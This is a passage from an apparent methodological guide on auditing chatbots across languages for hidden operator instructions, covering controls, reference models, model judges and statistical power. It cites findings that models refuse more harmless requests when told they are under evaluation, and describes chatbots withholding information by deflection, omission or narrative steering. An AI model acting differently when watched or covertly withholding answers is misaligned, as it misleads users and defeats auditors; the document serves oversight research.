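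*Apples to Apples?* (2026) argues that there is no reason in principle to expect a model to give paraphrases more similar probabilities than translations, because paraphrases can also carry different amounts of information. This argument is about probabilities, not the content of answers, but it is a good reason to measure the noise floor for each audit instead of borrowing a figure from another study. Ideally the auditor would reword the questions in both languages, because a model's answers may vary more in one of them.

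### Why a real gap does not reveal its cause

A lower average score in Hindi could mean that the models have weaker preferences in Hindi. It could also mean that their preferences are equally strong but point in different directions and cancel out, or that the Hindi scores are less reliable. Kumar compared the scores item by item to see which explanation fitted.

He first calculated how well an item's English score predicted its score after a change. The correlation, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none, was 0.48 when he reworded the item in English and 0.23 when he translated it. Rewording alone disturbed individual scores considerably, and translation disturbed them much more. The models preferred the same continuation as before in 65% to 74% of cases after rewording and in 54% to 63% after translation, which is not far above the 50% to 53% expected by chance.

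The models still had preferences, though. Their scores were on average 0.12 away from neutral in English and 0.11 to 0.16 away in most of the other languages. Hindi was lower, at 0.08, because the Hindi continuations were split into more tokens, and averaging over them diluted the effect of the one word that differed. When Kumar added up the log-probabilities instead, preferences in Hindi were as strong as in English.

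A model can have strong preferences on individual items and still have a nearly neutral average, because high and low scores partly cancel over hundreds of items. On the smartphone item, for example, Aya-23 scored 0.83 in English, 0.88 in Chinese and 0.32 in Spanish, while Qwen-2.5 scored 0.93 in English, 0.72 in Spanish and 0.41 in Swahili.

The scores were also reliable within Hindi and Spanish. When a model outside the test reworded the translated items in the same language, scores on the original and reworded items correlated at 0.84 in Hindi and 0.82 in Spanish. The rewordings were fairly gentle and kept the words that distinguished the two continuations, so these figures probably overstate the models' consistency. Still, they suggest that the models had stable preferences in Hindi that differed from their English ones.

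Poor translation explains only a little of the difference. Claude Opus 5.5 rated 69% of the translations as fully preserving the contrast between the two continuations. For these, the average drop beyond that from rewording was 0.018, versus 0.020 for all translations, and the correlation with English rose only from 0.23 to 0.27. Kumar couldn't tell whether the models associate different things with the same groups in different languages, or whether even a faithful translation changes what an item expresses.

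An auditor looking for hidden instructions has the same problem, and looking at individual questions helps. An instruction not to name the regulator should make the model name it less often on almost every question where it is a natural answer. Ordinary differences between languages are more likely to raise the rate on some questions and lower it on others. Two products with the same average gap between languages can therefore differ in their results on individual questions.

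The auditor's own mistakes can also hide a real gap. Kumar deliberately made two errors that are easy to make with these datasets, reversing StereoSet's labels and taking BBQ's answers in the wrong order, and the number of drops that passed the test fell from 28 to 0.

### The language of the question and the language of the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. When a user switches from English to Chinese, the language of the reasoning may switch too, so comparing the answers alone doesn't show which change made them differ. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, varied the input language and the reasoning language separately.

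They collected 847 moral dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and adapted another 1,048 from a Chinese benchmark. They translated each set into the other language and had models judge whether the narrator was in the wrong. To control the reasoning language, they used instructions such as "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese". They tested 13 models, nine of them in all four combinations of question and reasoning language. The results for Baidu's Ernie on the Reddit dilemmas show what this design can reveal:

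| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemma in English | 54.9% judged wrong | 33.7% judged wrong |
| Dilemma in Chinese | 57.4% judged wrong | 30.9% judged wrong |

The figure drops from 54.9% in ordinary English use to 30.9% in ordinary Chinese use. The full table shows that almost all of this drop came from the reasoning language. Changing the language of the dilemma moved the figure by less than 3 points.

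Ernie was an extreme case. Li and colleagues report that, averaged across the nine models, changing the reasoning language shifted the share of "wrong" verdicts on the Reddit dilemmas by 7.2 points, while changing the language of the dilemma shifted it by 3.5. For the Chinese dilemmas, the shifts were 6.9 and 3.3 points. The ratio, about two to one in both sets, was similar when they repeated the Reddit test on eight models with Google Translate.

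The exact ratio between the two effects is doubtful. For the Reddit dilemmas, the verdict rates that the paper lists for each model give average shifts of about 11 points for the reasoning language and 7 for the language of the text. For the Chinese dilemmas, the shifts are about 6 and 2 points. Some models also did not follow the instruction to reason in English about a Chinese text. Among models that mostly followed it, the ratio for the Chinese dilemmas was 1.6. The reasoning language still had the larger effect in each of these calculations.

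Li and colleagues also counted how many individual verdicts flipped. On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the reasoning language flipped roughly as many verdicts as changing the dilemma's language in all nine models. If changing the reasoning language still moved the overall rate further, fewer of its flips must have cancelled out. As in Kumar's study, much of what changed doesn't show in the average.

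For four of the nine models, changing the dilemma's language flipped clearly more verdicts than changing the reasoning language did on the Chinese dilemmas, but not on the other set. Li and colleagues call this hidden context-dependence, because a test on one set of questions would miss it. Their cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and the two sets differ in topic and style as well as origin. But an auditor who finds a product stable across languages on one subject can't assume it will be stable on another.

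An outsider can try a version of this experiment by asking the same question in Hungarian twice, requesting that the model reason in English the first time and in Hungarian the second. If the answers differ, a mistranslated question can't be the reason, because the question hasn't changed. The difference still wouldn't identify a hidden instruction, because the request itself may also affect the answer. In Li and colleagues' experiment, reasoning in Chinese was about a quarter as long as in English, so the models may have reasoned less.

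### Why a gap above the noise floor is not enough

An auditor who relies on the noise floor alone could wrongly conclude that a model has hidden operator instructions. In Kumar's results, eight of ten models had at least one language in which the drop passed the test, even though none of them had a system prompt. Asking more questions would produce more false positives, because smaller gaps that occur without hidden instructions would then exceed the noise floor.

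The gap must therefore also be specific to the suspected topic. Suppose the support bot names the data regulator 15 percentage points more often in German than in English. The auditor could then ask where to complain about a delayed flight or a faulty appliance. If the German answers name the relevant authority about 15 points more often for those questions too, the bot probably just mentions authorities more in German. If the gap appears only for data protection, a general difference in ability or style doesn't explain it well.

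Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 political questions in Chinese and English, then translated each pair of answers into the same language. Nine research assistants chose the answer more favourable to China's government without knowing which language each prompt had been in. On questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. On questions about other subjects, they chose it about 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

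Waight and colleagues attribute this gap to training data, even though it is large and specific to one topic. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic showed it, although the two companies write their instructions separately. A similar pattern appeared across 37 other countries, where answers in the national language tended to favour the government more if the press was less free. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article by the same researchers, reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 across 38 countries. Training data is a far more plausible explanation for this pattern than separate hidden instructions for each language.

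GPT-5.2's refusals to discuss race in English were also concentrated on one topic, probably because of uneven safety training. Checking that a gap is specific to the suspected topic removes many false accusations, but gaps caused by training data, safety training or culture-bound questions can still pass this check. To distinguish them from gaps caused by an operator's instruction, an auditor also needs a reference model.

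## Choosing prompts, controls and scores

Before sending any prompts, an auditor should decide which instruction they suspect, which questions it would affect, which similar questions it would not affect, and how to score the answers. Answers in two languages will always differ on some questions by chance, so someone who makes these choices after reading the answers can find a gap in almost any product.

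In a hypothetical case, a publisher offers a news chatbot in Hungarian and German. The publisher's owner also owns a chemical company, and Hungarian readers complain that the chatbot won't discuss pollution from the company's plants.

### Writing the sensitive questions

The auditor starts by writing down the suspected instruction as an operator might have worded it: "Decline questions about pollution from the owner's plants." This specifies the topic and the behaviour to look for. "The chatbot favours its owner" would be too vague, because almost any odd answer would seem to confirm it. An auditor with no specific suspicion can try many topics, but must then retest any apparent finding with new questions.

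The sensitive prompts should be questions that readers might really ask, and some should be blunter than others. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026), a study of Chinese political censorship, used prompts at four levels from neutral to provocative. If a chatbot refuses only the provocative versions, the cause is more likely to be general caution than a rule about the topic.

The prompts also shouldn't look like a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) told four open-weight models that the conversation was a scored safety evaluation. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 6.9% to 11.3% in five Indic languages, but by only 1.1 percentage points in English. Prompts that reveal the test can therefore create a gap between languages.

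### Matching each question with a control

A matched control has the same form as a sensitive prompt but covers a topic that the suspected instruction shouldn't affect. The closest match changes only the names. If the sensitive prompt asks whether the owner's plant has polluted the river, the control asks the same question about a competitor's plant with a similar record.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote three versions of each request for help with lawful political activity, set in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. Only the city names and the word for the government changed. In English, four Chinese-developed models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set abroad and 28.5% of the fictional ones. The fictional version is a useful extra control because it shows that naming a place doesn't by itself cause many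 more refusals.

Some topics have no control that differs only in name. Frank paired Chinese events with Western ones, such as Tiananmen Square with the Kent State shootings, which differ in other ways too. He left three confounded prompts out of the comparison and checked that a reference model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, answered all 64 prompts neutrally.

A looser option is a set of milder questions on the same general subject. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked 145 questions about Chinese politics, 30 of which they judged to be less sensitive. They then confirmed that a censored Chinese search engine returned information on those 30. A set like this shows whether a model avoids the whole subject, but the milder questions may also be easier to answer.

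The reference models' answers usually reveal a bad control. If these models refuse questions about the owner's plants more often than questions about the competitor's, even within one language, the two sets probably aren't equally difficult or provocative. If they answer both sets but the chatbot often refuses both, the hidden instruction may cover all industrial pollution, and subtracting the controls would hide its effect.

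Both sets also need the same amount of background. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), Gemini refused 98% of questions about Swiss referendums in German when the prompt was brief, but only 13% when the prompt gave full context. Grok refused more often on the longer prompts, rejecting 50% to 73% of questions in French and 22% to 27% in German, compared with under 9% elsewhere.

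### Translating in pairs

The auditor can use machine translation, hire translators, or ask native speakers to write each question afresh. Machine translation is cheapest but needs the most checking. In their study of moral dilemmas, Li and colleagues used a program to score how similar each translation was in meaning to the original, and two bilingual speakers checked samples. Some translations scored low only because they had replaced an idiom or the name of a website, so a low-scoring translation needs checking but may still be usable.

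Kumar found translation errors that an auditor could easily repeat. The name Ebony was translated as the word for the wood, and "African American" became "African". Only 55% of the Korean translations fully preserved the contrast between the two continuations, mostly because one continuation was more polite than the other. In an audit, the same error could make the question about the owner's plant more polite than the one about the competitor's. A native speaker should therefore compare each translated sensitive prompt with both its control and the original.

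A correct translation can still change what a prompt tests. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), AI safety institutes and other public bodies jointly tested two models in ten languages. One prompt about copyright involved *The Waste Land*. The reviewers of the Cantonese answers worked from Canadian law, under which the poem's copyright had expired, so the request was no longer harmful. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting names, places and literary references to each language's setting. An auditor who does this should adapt a sensitive prompt and its control in the same way.

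If a translation is faulty, the auditor should drop the question and its control from both languages, ideally before reading any of the chatbot's answers.

### Subtracting the controls

Suppose the chatbot refuses questions at these rates:

| | Owner's plants (sensitive) | Competitor's plants (control) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian (language A) | 30% | 5% | 25 points |
| German (language B) | 6% | 4% | 2 points |

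The difference in differences, *D*, is the gap between sensitive and control prompts in one language, minus the same gap in the other. With *S* for the refusal rate on sensitive prompts and *C* for the rate on controls:

*D* = (*S*<sub>A</sub> − *C*<sub>A</sub>) − (*S*<sub>B</sub> − *C*<sub>B</sub>) = (30 − 5) − (6 − 4) = 23 points

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that makes the chatbot refuse more in Hungarian regardless of topic, such as weaker ability in the language. It changes little here because the control rates are almost equal. If the chatbot had refused 25% of the Hungarian controls, *D* would be only 3 points, and most of the apparent effect would come from a general reluctance to answer in Hungarian.

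This works exactly only if general weakness adds the same number of percentage points to the refusal rates for both kinds of question. It might multiply the rates instead. If German refusal rates of 10% and 4% tripled in Hungarian, to 30% and 12%, *D* would be 12 points without any hidden instruction. Repeating the calculation with odds (refusals divided by other answers) helps to detect such cases. In the tripled case, the sensitive topic multiplies the odds of refusal by nearly the same amount in both languages, 2.7 in German and 3.1 in Hungarian. With the chatbot's actual rates, it multiplies them by 1.5 in German and 8.1 in Hungarian, so the difference between the languages remains.

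The subtraction does not remove effects specific to that combination of language and topic, such as a slant in the training data. Hungarian newspapers, for example, may have covered the owner's plants mainly in stories about a bitter legal dispute. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that a developer's region affects the training data, the supported languages and the moderation policy together, which makes these influences hard to separate from outside.

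### Subtracting the reference models

Reference models help with the part that remains. The auditor sends them the same prompts in both languages and calculates *D* for each. If their average is 3 points, the estimate for the chatbot falls to 20:

*D*<sub>chatbot</sub> − *D*<sub>reference</sub> = 23 − 3 = 20 points

This assumes that the chatbot would also have shown 3 points without the hidden instruction. The assumption is safest when the reference is the same underlying model without the publisher's system prompt, because both then have the same training data. An outsider can set this up if they know which model the chatbot uses and can download it or buy direct access. Another developer's model may have learned less from Hungarian newspapers, so the auditor would subtract too little. The auditor would subtract too much if the reference model had a similar instruction.

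The choice of reference models can decide the result. Liu and colleagues also calculated a difference in differences by developers' country instead of by language, to test whether the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was wider for political requests than for other harmful ones. The estimate was 18.4 points with all eight models, 16.8 without GPT-4o, and −0.9 without GPT-4o and Gemini. When they reassigned the "Chinese" and "American" labels in all 70 possible ways, about a quarter of the assignments gave an estimate at least as large as the one from the real labels.

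It is therefore better to report each reference model separately than to give only the average. If three models are at 2, 3 and 4 points, their average of 3 is a good basis for subtraction. Models at −12, 1 and 20 points also average 3, but one of them comes close to the chatbot's 23 without any known instruction.

### Deciding what counts as withholding an answer

The example so far counts only refusals, but a chatbot can keep information from readers in other ways. Suppose inspectors fined the owner's plant for a spill in 2024, and a reader asks whether the plant has polluted the river:

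| Category | Invented answer |
|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't discuss this topic." |
| Deflection | "For environmental questions, please contact the company." |
| Omission | An accurate description of the plant and its filters that leaves out the fine |
| Narrative steering | An account that presents the fine as part of a campaign by competitors |
| Factual error | "Inspectors have never fined the plant." |

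An auditor who counts only refusals can mistake a difference in how the chatbot avoids answering for a difference in what it withholds. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, deflections made up 23% of the Chinese-developed models' answers to political requests in Chinese, but 2% in English. Suppose the chatbot deflected 20% of the German questions about the owner's plants, and 1% of the questions in each of the other three groups. If the auditor counts deflections along with refusals, the rates become 31% and 6% in Hungarian, and 26% and 5% in German. *D* then falls from 23 points to 4. The chatbot is withholding answers about the owner's plants in both languages, mostly by refusing in Hungarian and mostly by deflecting in German, so the auditor would have to compare it with reference models within each language to detect this.

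Narrative steering is harder to count than refusals because the chatbot does answer. Frank scored answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure propaganda) and gave refusals a 0. He left refusals out of the averages because the zeros would have made a model that refuses often look more neutral than it was. Qwen3.5-4B, a small Chinese model, refused none of 16 politically sensitive questions in Chinese, but its answers averaged 5.00.

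To score omissions and errors, the auditor can list in advance the facts a good answer must contain. Pan and Xu, for example, required any answer about Gao Yu to state that she is a journalist who was arrested. They divided completely inaccurate answers into those that disputed the question, avoided the key information or made something up.

Simple rules for detecting refusals may not carry over between languages. Pan and Xu looked for typical phrases in answers of up to 100 characters, but 100 characters hold much more information in Chinese than in English. Vij and colleagues' reviewers found that models avoided direct refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where these would seem impolite, so a search for "I can't" and its translations would miss some refusals. Liu and colleagues counted blocks by a platform's filter together with the model's own refusals, but the two are worth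 recording separately because they point to different causes.

The auditor can develop the scoring rule on a few trial questions that the audit itself won't use, and should then leave it alone.

### Using a model as the judge

An audit can produce thousands of answers, so researchers often use another language model to score them. These judges don't apply the same standard in every language. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave several judges the same questions and answers in 23 languages. On a scale of 1 to 5, average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages, with Hindi and Hebrew near the top and Italian, French and Spanish near the bottom.

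Zhou and colleagues had also translated the judges' instructions, which can itself change the scores. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) found that translating the instructions raised the average score Gemma 3 gave to identical texts by 0.83 points and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. But Zhou and colleagues saw a similar pattern in reward models, which are trained to score answers and received no instructions. With one pass mark for all languages, the share of answers that passed differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points. These evaluators still usually picked the better of two answers more than 90% of the time, so that common check does not reveal the problem.

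An auditor should use the same judge and the same instructions throughout. Yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer mentions the fine, seem safer than grades. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured judges' consistency across languages with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The highest kappa was 0.54 for yes-or-no judgements and 0.32 for grades.

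If a judge is more generous in one language, the difference in differences cancels the effect, provided it raises scores equally on sensitive and control prompts. It doesn't cancel errors that occur only on the sensitive topic. When Frank compared judges on 96 answers about politically sensitive Chinese subjects, a human rater classed 16% as evasive, Claude Haiku 4.5 classed 32% and Gemini 2.5 Flash classed 45%. The models tended to treat incomplete answers as evasive. If a judge wrongly flagged 10% of the Hungarian answers about the owner's plants and made no other mistakes, those errors would add 10 points to *D*.

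### Checking the judge in each language

Researchers often check a model judge only in the languages where checking is easiest. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveyed 33 papers that used model judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. In 23 of them, researchers compared the judge's answers with people's judgments or known answers in at least one language, sometimes only in English.

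A judge's agreement with human reviewers can vary a lot between languages. In Vij and colleagues' exercise, the judge and the reviewers disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, with the highest rates in Telugu (15.0%) and Japanese (18.9%). In the most common disagreement, the model opened with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the judge accepted the answer. In *AfriGuard* (2026), which tests safety in African languages, people agreed with more than 87% of the judge's labels. Raw percentages can make a judge look better than it is, because if 90% of answers aren't refusals, a judge that never reports a refusal is right 90% of the time.

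Checking a judge model's labels requires native speakers, because a second model can miss the judge's errors. Garg and colleagues asked one native speaker per Indic language to review 320 of the judge's refusal labels. Agreement between speaker and judge (kappa) was between 0.85 and 0.91 in four languages, but 0.56 in Telugu. A second model judge had agreed with the first at 0.86 or higher in every language, including Telugu. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) notes that a judge can be consistent and still systematically wrong. Four prompts caused 46 of the 68 disagreements in Telugu, so reading the disagreements may reveal a fault that is easy to fix. The reviewers could see the judge's labels, which may have increased agreement.

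For the chatbot audit, two native speakers of each language should independently score a sample of answers from the chatbot and the reference models to both sensitive and control prompts, without seeing the judge's labels. The auditor can then calculate kappa for each language and category, and check whether the judge reports too many or too few cases. On 128 Chinese answers, Frank's two raters agreed perfectly about refusals, but their kappa for evasion was only 0.40. A category with such low agreement needs a clearer definition before anyone relies on it. If the judge performs badly in Hungarian, people should score all the answers in both languages, so that the auditor isn't comparing human scores with a model's.

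### Keeping the settings equal

The auditor has to test the chatbot that readers use, because querying the underlying model directly may bypass the publisher's system prompt. But consumer products may adapt their answers to a user's location, account language and earlier conversations. If one tester uses an old account in Budapest and another uses a new account in Berlin, the auditor is comparing two users as well as two languages. It is better for one person to send all the prompts from the same place and account, with memory off and a new conversation for each prompt. Repeating part of the audit with a different location or account language shows whether the gap between languages depends on either.

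Web search is a bigger problem because a Hungarian question will tend to bring up Hungarian pages, which may describe the owner's plants differently than German pages do. The controls don't remove this difference because it is specific to both the language and the topic. The auditor should turn search off if possible, and otherwise save the sources that each answer cites. Reference models need the same search setting as the chatbot, or comparing them with it won't correct for the effect of search.

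Temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, also affects how often the model refuses. Outsiders usually can't change it in a consumer product, so they need to ask each question several times. Pan and Xu asked each model every question in 100 conversations, in a new random order each time. They used the recommended temperature, then repeated the procedure at other temperatures to see whether the results held.

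The publisher may update the model or its system prompt during the audit. If the auditor collects all the Hungarian answers in one week and all the German ones in the next, an update in between can look like a difference between languages. The auditor can prevent this by sending the prompts in random order, mixing both languages and both kinds of question. The auditor can also send a small fixed set of prompts every day. If the answers to these suddenly change, the auditor should analyse the audit answers from before and after that date separately.

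## Testing the difference and deciding how many queries to send

The news chatbot's difference in differences of 23 points comes from a limited number of answers, so asking the same questions again would give a slightly different figure. A statistical test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. The auditor has to decide in advance how many answers to collect, because a small audit will often miss a hidden instruction.

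### A test for a changed system prompt

The closest existing tool is the test that Kröger and Barkett used to detect changes in a system prompt. They took it from Prompt Detective, a method for checking whether someone is using a company's prompt without permission. It works as follows:

1. Ask a few open-ended questions several times each, before and after the suspected change.
2. Convert every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers from a separate model that gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings.
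3. Average the embeddings in each batch and calculate the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and lower the more they diverge.
4. For each question, pool the answers from both batches, deal them at random into two new batches, and calculate the similarity again. Repeat this many times.
5. Count how often the shuffled batches are at least as dissimilar as the real ones. This share is the p-value.

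If nothing has changed, the batch an answer came from doesn't matter, so the real batches should look like the shuffled ones. If only 12 of 1,000 shuffles give batches at least as dissimilar as the real ones, the p-value is 0.012, so the test detects a change at the usual 5% threshold.

Kröger and Barkett tried this with three kinds of slanted system prompt, using five questions for each kind. The first gave the model a religious outlook. The second made it sympathetic to a conspiracy theory or political scandal but told it to let this show only indirectly, and the questions never mentioned the theory. The third was Grok 4's published system prompt, which they rewrote by hand to favour a conservative Christian worldview. For comparison, they ran the test on batches with identical system prompts.

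| Slant | Model | Changes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Conspiracy | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Conspiracy | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Conspiracy | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Christian conservative | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

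These detection rates are excellent for five questions, although all 37 Grok detections involve the same rewritten prompt. The false alarm rates are less informative because the comparison batches had identical system prompts. Harmless edits, such as fixing a typo or adding a line about opening hours, also change the prompt, and Kröger and Barkett acknowledge that even typographical errors can set off the test. Because the test detects only that something changed, someone still has to read the answers to find out whether the change matters.

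### Why the test doesn't work between languages

Embeddings reflect the language of a text as well as its meaning, so a test comparing a batch of Hungarian answers with a batch of German answers would almost certainly detect a difference even if the chatbot were honest.

Lin, Li and colleagues measured this in *Steering beyond Language* (2026), using embeddings from Llama 2 7B. They compared each sentence with its translation and with an unrelated sentence in the same language as the original. The unrelated sentence was closer in 36.2% of comparisons. *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) also found strong grouping by language in multilingual-e5-large, which, unlike Llama 2 7B, was built to produce embeddings.

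Other embedding models do better. In *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (2025), the upper layers of the mGTE model seemed to represent English and Japanese sentences by meaning, largely regardless of language. But the permutation test is sensitive to any consistent difference, so with enough answers even a faint trace of the language would produce a significant result. Translating all the answers into English first doesn't solve this either, because traces of the original language remain, as Feng and colleagues showed with their classifier.

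The test also needs a baseline from before the change, and none exists if the publisher's instruction has been in place since the chatbot launched. The auditor could instead compare the chatbot, one language at a time, with a copy of the same model that lacks the publisher's system prompt, but any routine system prompt would probably produce a positive result.

Scoring the answers avoids both problems. Once the auditor has marked each answer as a refusal or not, a Hungarian refusal counts the same as a German one, no matter how much their embeddings differ. The difference in differences then uses the control questions and reference models in place of the missing baseline.

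### How many answers a simple comparison needs

The simplest case is a comparison of two rates. In an experiment by the security company CrowdStrike, a model wrote insecure code in 19% of answers normally and in 27.2% when the prompt contained a politically sensitive detail. To plan a test for a gap of that size, let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two rates and *n* the number of independent answers in each group:

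*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The square brackets contain the random variation of single answers in the two groups. The figure 1.96 sets the false positive rate at 5%, because chance alone moves the measured gap more than 1.96 standard errors from zero only 5% of the time. The 0.84 adds enough margin for the test to detect a real gap 80% of the time. With these rates:

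*n* = 7.84 × (0.154 + 0.198) / 0.082² ≈ 410

The auditor therefore needs about 410 answers in each group, or 820 in total. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many answers.

With 250 answers per group, power falls to about 59%, so about four in ten such tests would miss the effect. The tests that detect it would exaggerate it on average, because a measured gap has to exceed about 7.4 points to pass. Gaps that pass would average nearly 11 points, although the true gap is 8.2. An auditor who plans a follow-up around the 11-point figure will collect too few answers and may wrongly conclude that the first result was a fluke.

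### Repeated answers to the same question

The formula holds only if the answers are independent. If the auditor asks each of ten questions 41 times, the total is 410, but if one question is worded provocatively, all 41 answers to it may be refusals.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) compared scores from two kinds of 100-problem test on a mathematics benchmark made from templates. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the test used one problem from each of 100 templates, and 9.2 points when it used ten variants of each of ten templates.

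Statisticians describe this loss with the design effect, the factor by which similarity within groups increases the variance. If the auditor collects *k* answers per question, the design effect is 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ. The intraclass correlation ρ is 0 if answers to the same question are no more alike than answers to different questions, and 1 if answers to the same question are always the same. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent answers.

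Żatuchin (2026), in *Who Gets Named*, calculated the design effect for a set of chatbot answers. He asked four models to recommend estate agents, car salespeople and insurance brokers in several European countries, and recorded whether they named a person. He sent each of the 120 prompts to each model five times, giving 20 answers per prompt and 2,400 in total. With ρ at 0.258, the design effect was 1 + 19 × 0.258 = 5.90, so the 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent answers.

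Nine of Żatuchin's prompts also had exact translations. The models named someone in 36.7% of answers to the English versions and 15.6% to the local-language ones. If all 180 answers in each group were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance only a few times in a million. After correcting for the repeated prompts, he got a p-value of 0.074, which isn't significant at the 5% level. Without this correction, an auditor could have published an accusation with very high confidence based on nine prompts.

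With Żatuchin's ρ, an auditor who needs the equivalent of 410 independent answers per group has these options:

| Answers per question | Questions needed | Answers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 410 | 410 |
| 5 | 167 | 835 |
| 10 | 137 | 1,370 |

With only 50 questions, no amount of repetition would be enough. Repeated answers to one question are equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent answers, or about 3.9 here, so 50 questions can provide the equivalent of at most 194. Asking each of the 50 questions five times would provide the equivalent of about 123 independent answers, and power to detect the 8.2-point gap would fall from 59% to about 33%.

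Repeating the scoring helps even less, because a judge model that misreads an answer once will probably misread it again. In tests reported in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one item by the same model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

### Comparing question by question

These figures are somewhat pessimistic for an audit that asks the same questions in both languages. A question that is provocative in both Hungarian and German raises both refusal rates, and the effect disappears when the auditor subtracts one from the other. The best way to use this is to average the repeated answers to each question in each language, subtract one average from the other, and run the test on these differences, with each question counted as a single unit.

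Kumar's sign-flip test, which he used to compare stereotype scores across languages, can also test a difference in differences. For each sensitive question and its control, the auditor calculates one value of *D*, subtracts the reference models' value, and flips the signs of the results at random. The test needs at least six sets of questions. With five, there are only 32 ways to assign the signs, so even if all five results point the same way, the p-value can't go below 2/32, or about 6%.

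Kumar also checked how small a shift his test could detect. He took scores for reworded English questions, where the true shift was zero, and added shifts of known size. With about 360 questions per language, he found:

| Size of the added shift | Detected |
|---|---|
| 0.06 | 94% |
| 0.04 | 70% |
| 0.02 | 19% |

The test raised no false alarms in 34,800 checks on scores he had left unchanged. But the average gaps he had found between real languages ranged from 0.007 to 0.030, and the test misses most shifts of that size. He therefore warns that the drops the test did detect are probably larger than the true ones, for the same reason as in the CrowdStrike example.

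The sample-size formula is simpler for a test on differences, which needs (1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ² questions, where σ is the standard deviation of the differences and δ is the shift to detect. Kumar's σ was 0.208, so a single test needs about 850 questions per language to detect a shift of 0.02. His detection rates, however, include a correction for running 30 tests at once. By the same formula, a single test with 360 questions would detect a 0.02 shift about 45% of the time, so the correction accounts for much of the drop to 19%.

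### What a difference in differences costs

A difference in differences compares four groups of answers instead of two, and the random variation in all four adds up. If the rates are similar, each group has to be twice as large as in a simple comparison to detect an effect of the same size. There are also twice as many groups, so the total number of answers is four times as large. Detecting an 8.2-point gap takes about 820 answers in a simple comparison and about 3,300 in a difference in differences.

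Medical researchers have the same problem when they test whether a drug works better in one group of patients than in another. According to *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials*, a trial is generally large enough to detect a difference between subgroups if that difference is twice the drug's overall effect. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a difference equal to the overall effect would require four times as many patients.

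Subtracting a reference model's result adds four more groups and again multiplies the total by four, to about 13,000 answers for the same 8.2 points. Half of those answers come from the reference model, and they may cost little if the auditor can run it directly. Pairing the answers by question should reduce the total, but the auditor would need a pilot to find out by how much.

Large effects are much cheaper. For the news chatbot, the refusal rates were 30% and 5% in Hungarian and 6% and 4% in German:

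*n* = 7.84 × (0.210 + 0.048 + 0.056 + 0.038) / 0.23² ≈ 52

The formula requires about 52 independent answers in each of the four groups, or 208 in all. The auditor should collect more, because the formula relies on a normal approximation that works badly with small counts, and a 4% refusal rate means only about two refusals in 52 answers.

*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) reports a similar problem in testing whether models had seen benchmark questions during training. Sample sizes based on a normal approximation failed in all nine of the setups that had passed the validity checks. Simulating the planned test worked. An auditor can do this by generating artificial answers with the expected refusal rates, running the exact analysis on them, repeating both steps a few thousand times, and counting how often the analysis detects the effect. A pilot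 with separate questions can provide estimates of the refusal rates and the correlation between repeated answers.

The same simulation shows how informative a negative result is, so auditors should report the smallest effect they had an 80% chance of detecting.

### Behaviour that appears only occasionally

Some hidden instructions affect only a small share of answers. If an auditor asks 30 questions and never sees the suspected behaviour, it could still be fairly common. A behaviour that appears at rate *p* stays out of sight in all *n* answers with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with seeing nothing:

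*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

If a behaviour appears in none of 30 answers, the auditor can rule out only rates above 9.5%, at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of answers approximates this limit. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 prompts.

This limit applies only to the kind of question the auditor asked, so it doesn't cover conditional instructions such as WhatsApp's rule for users who mention a lawyer.

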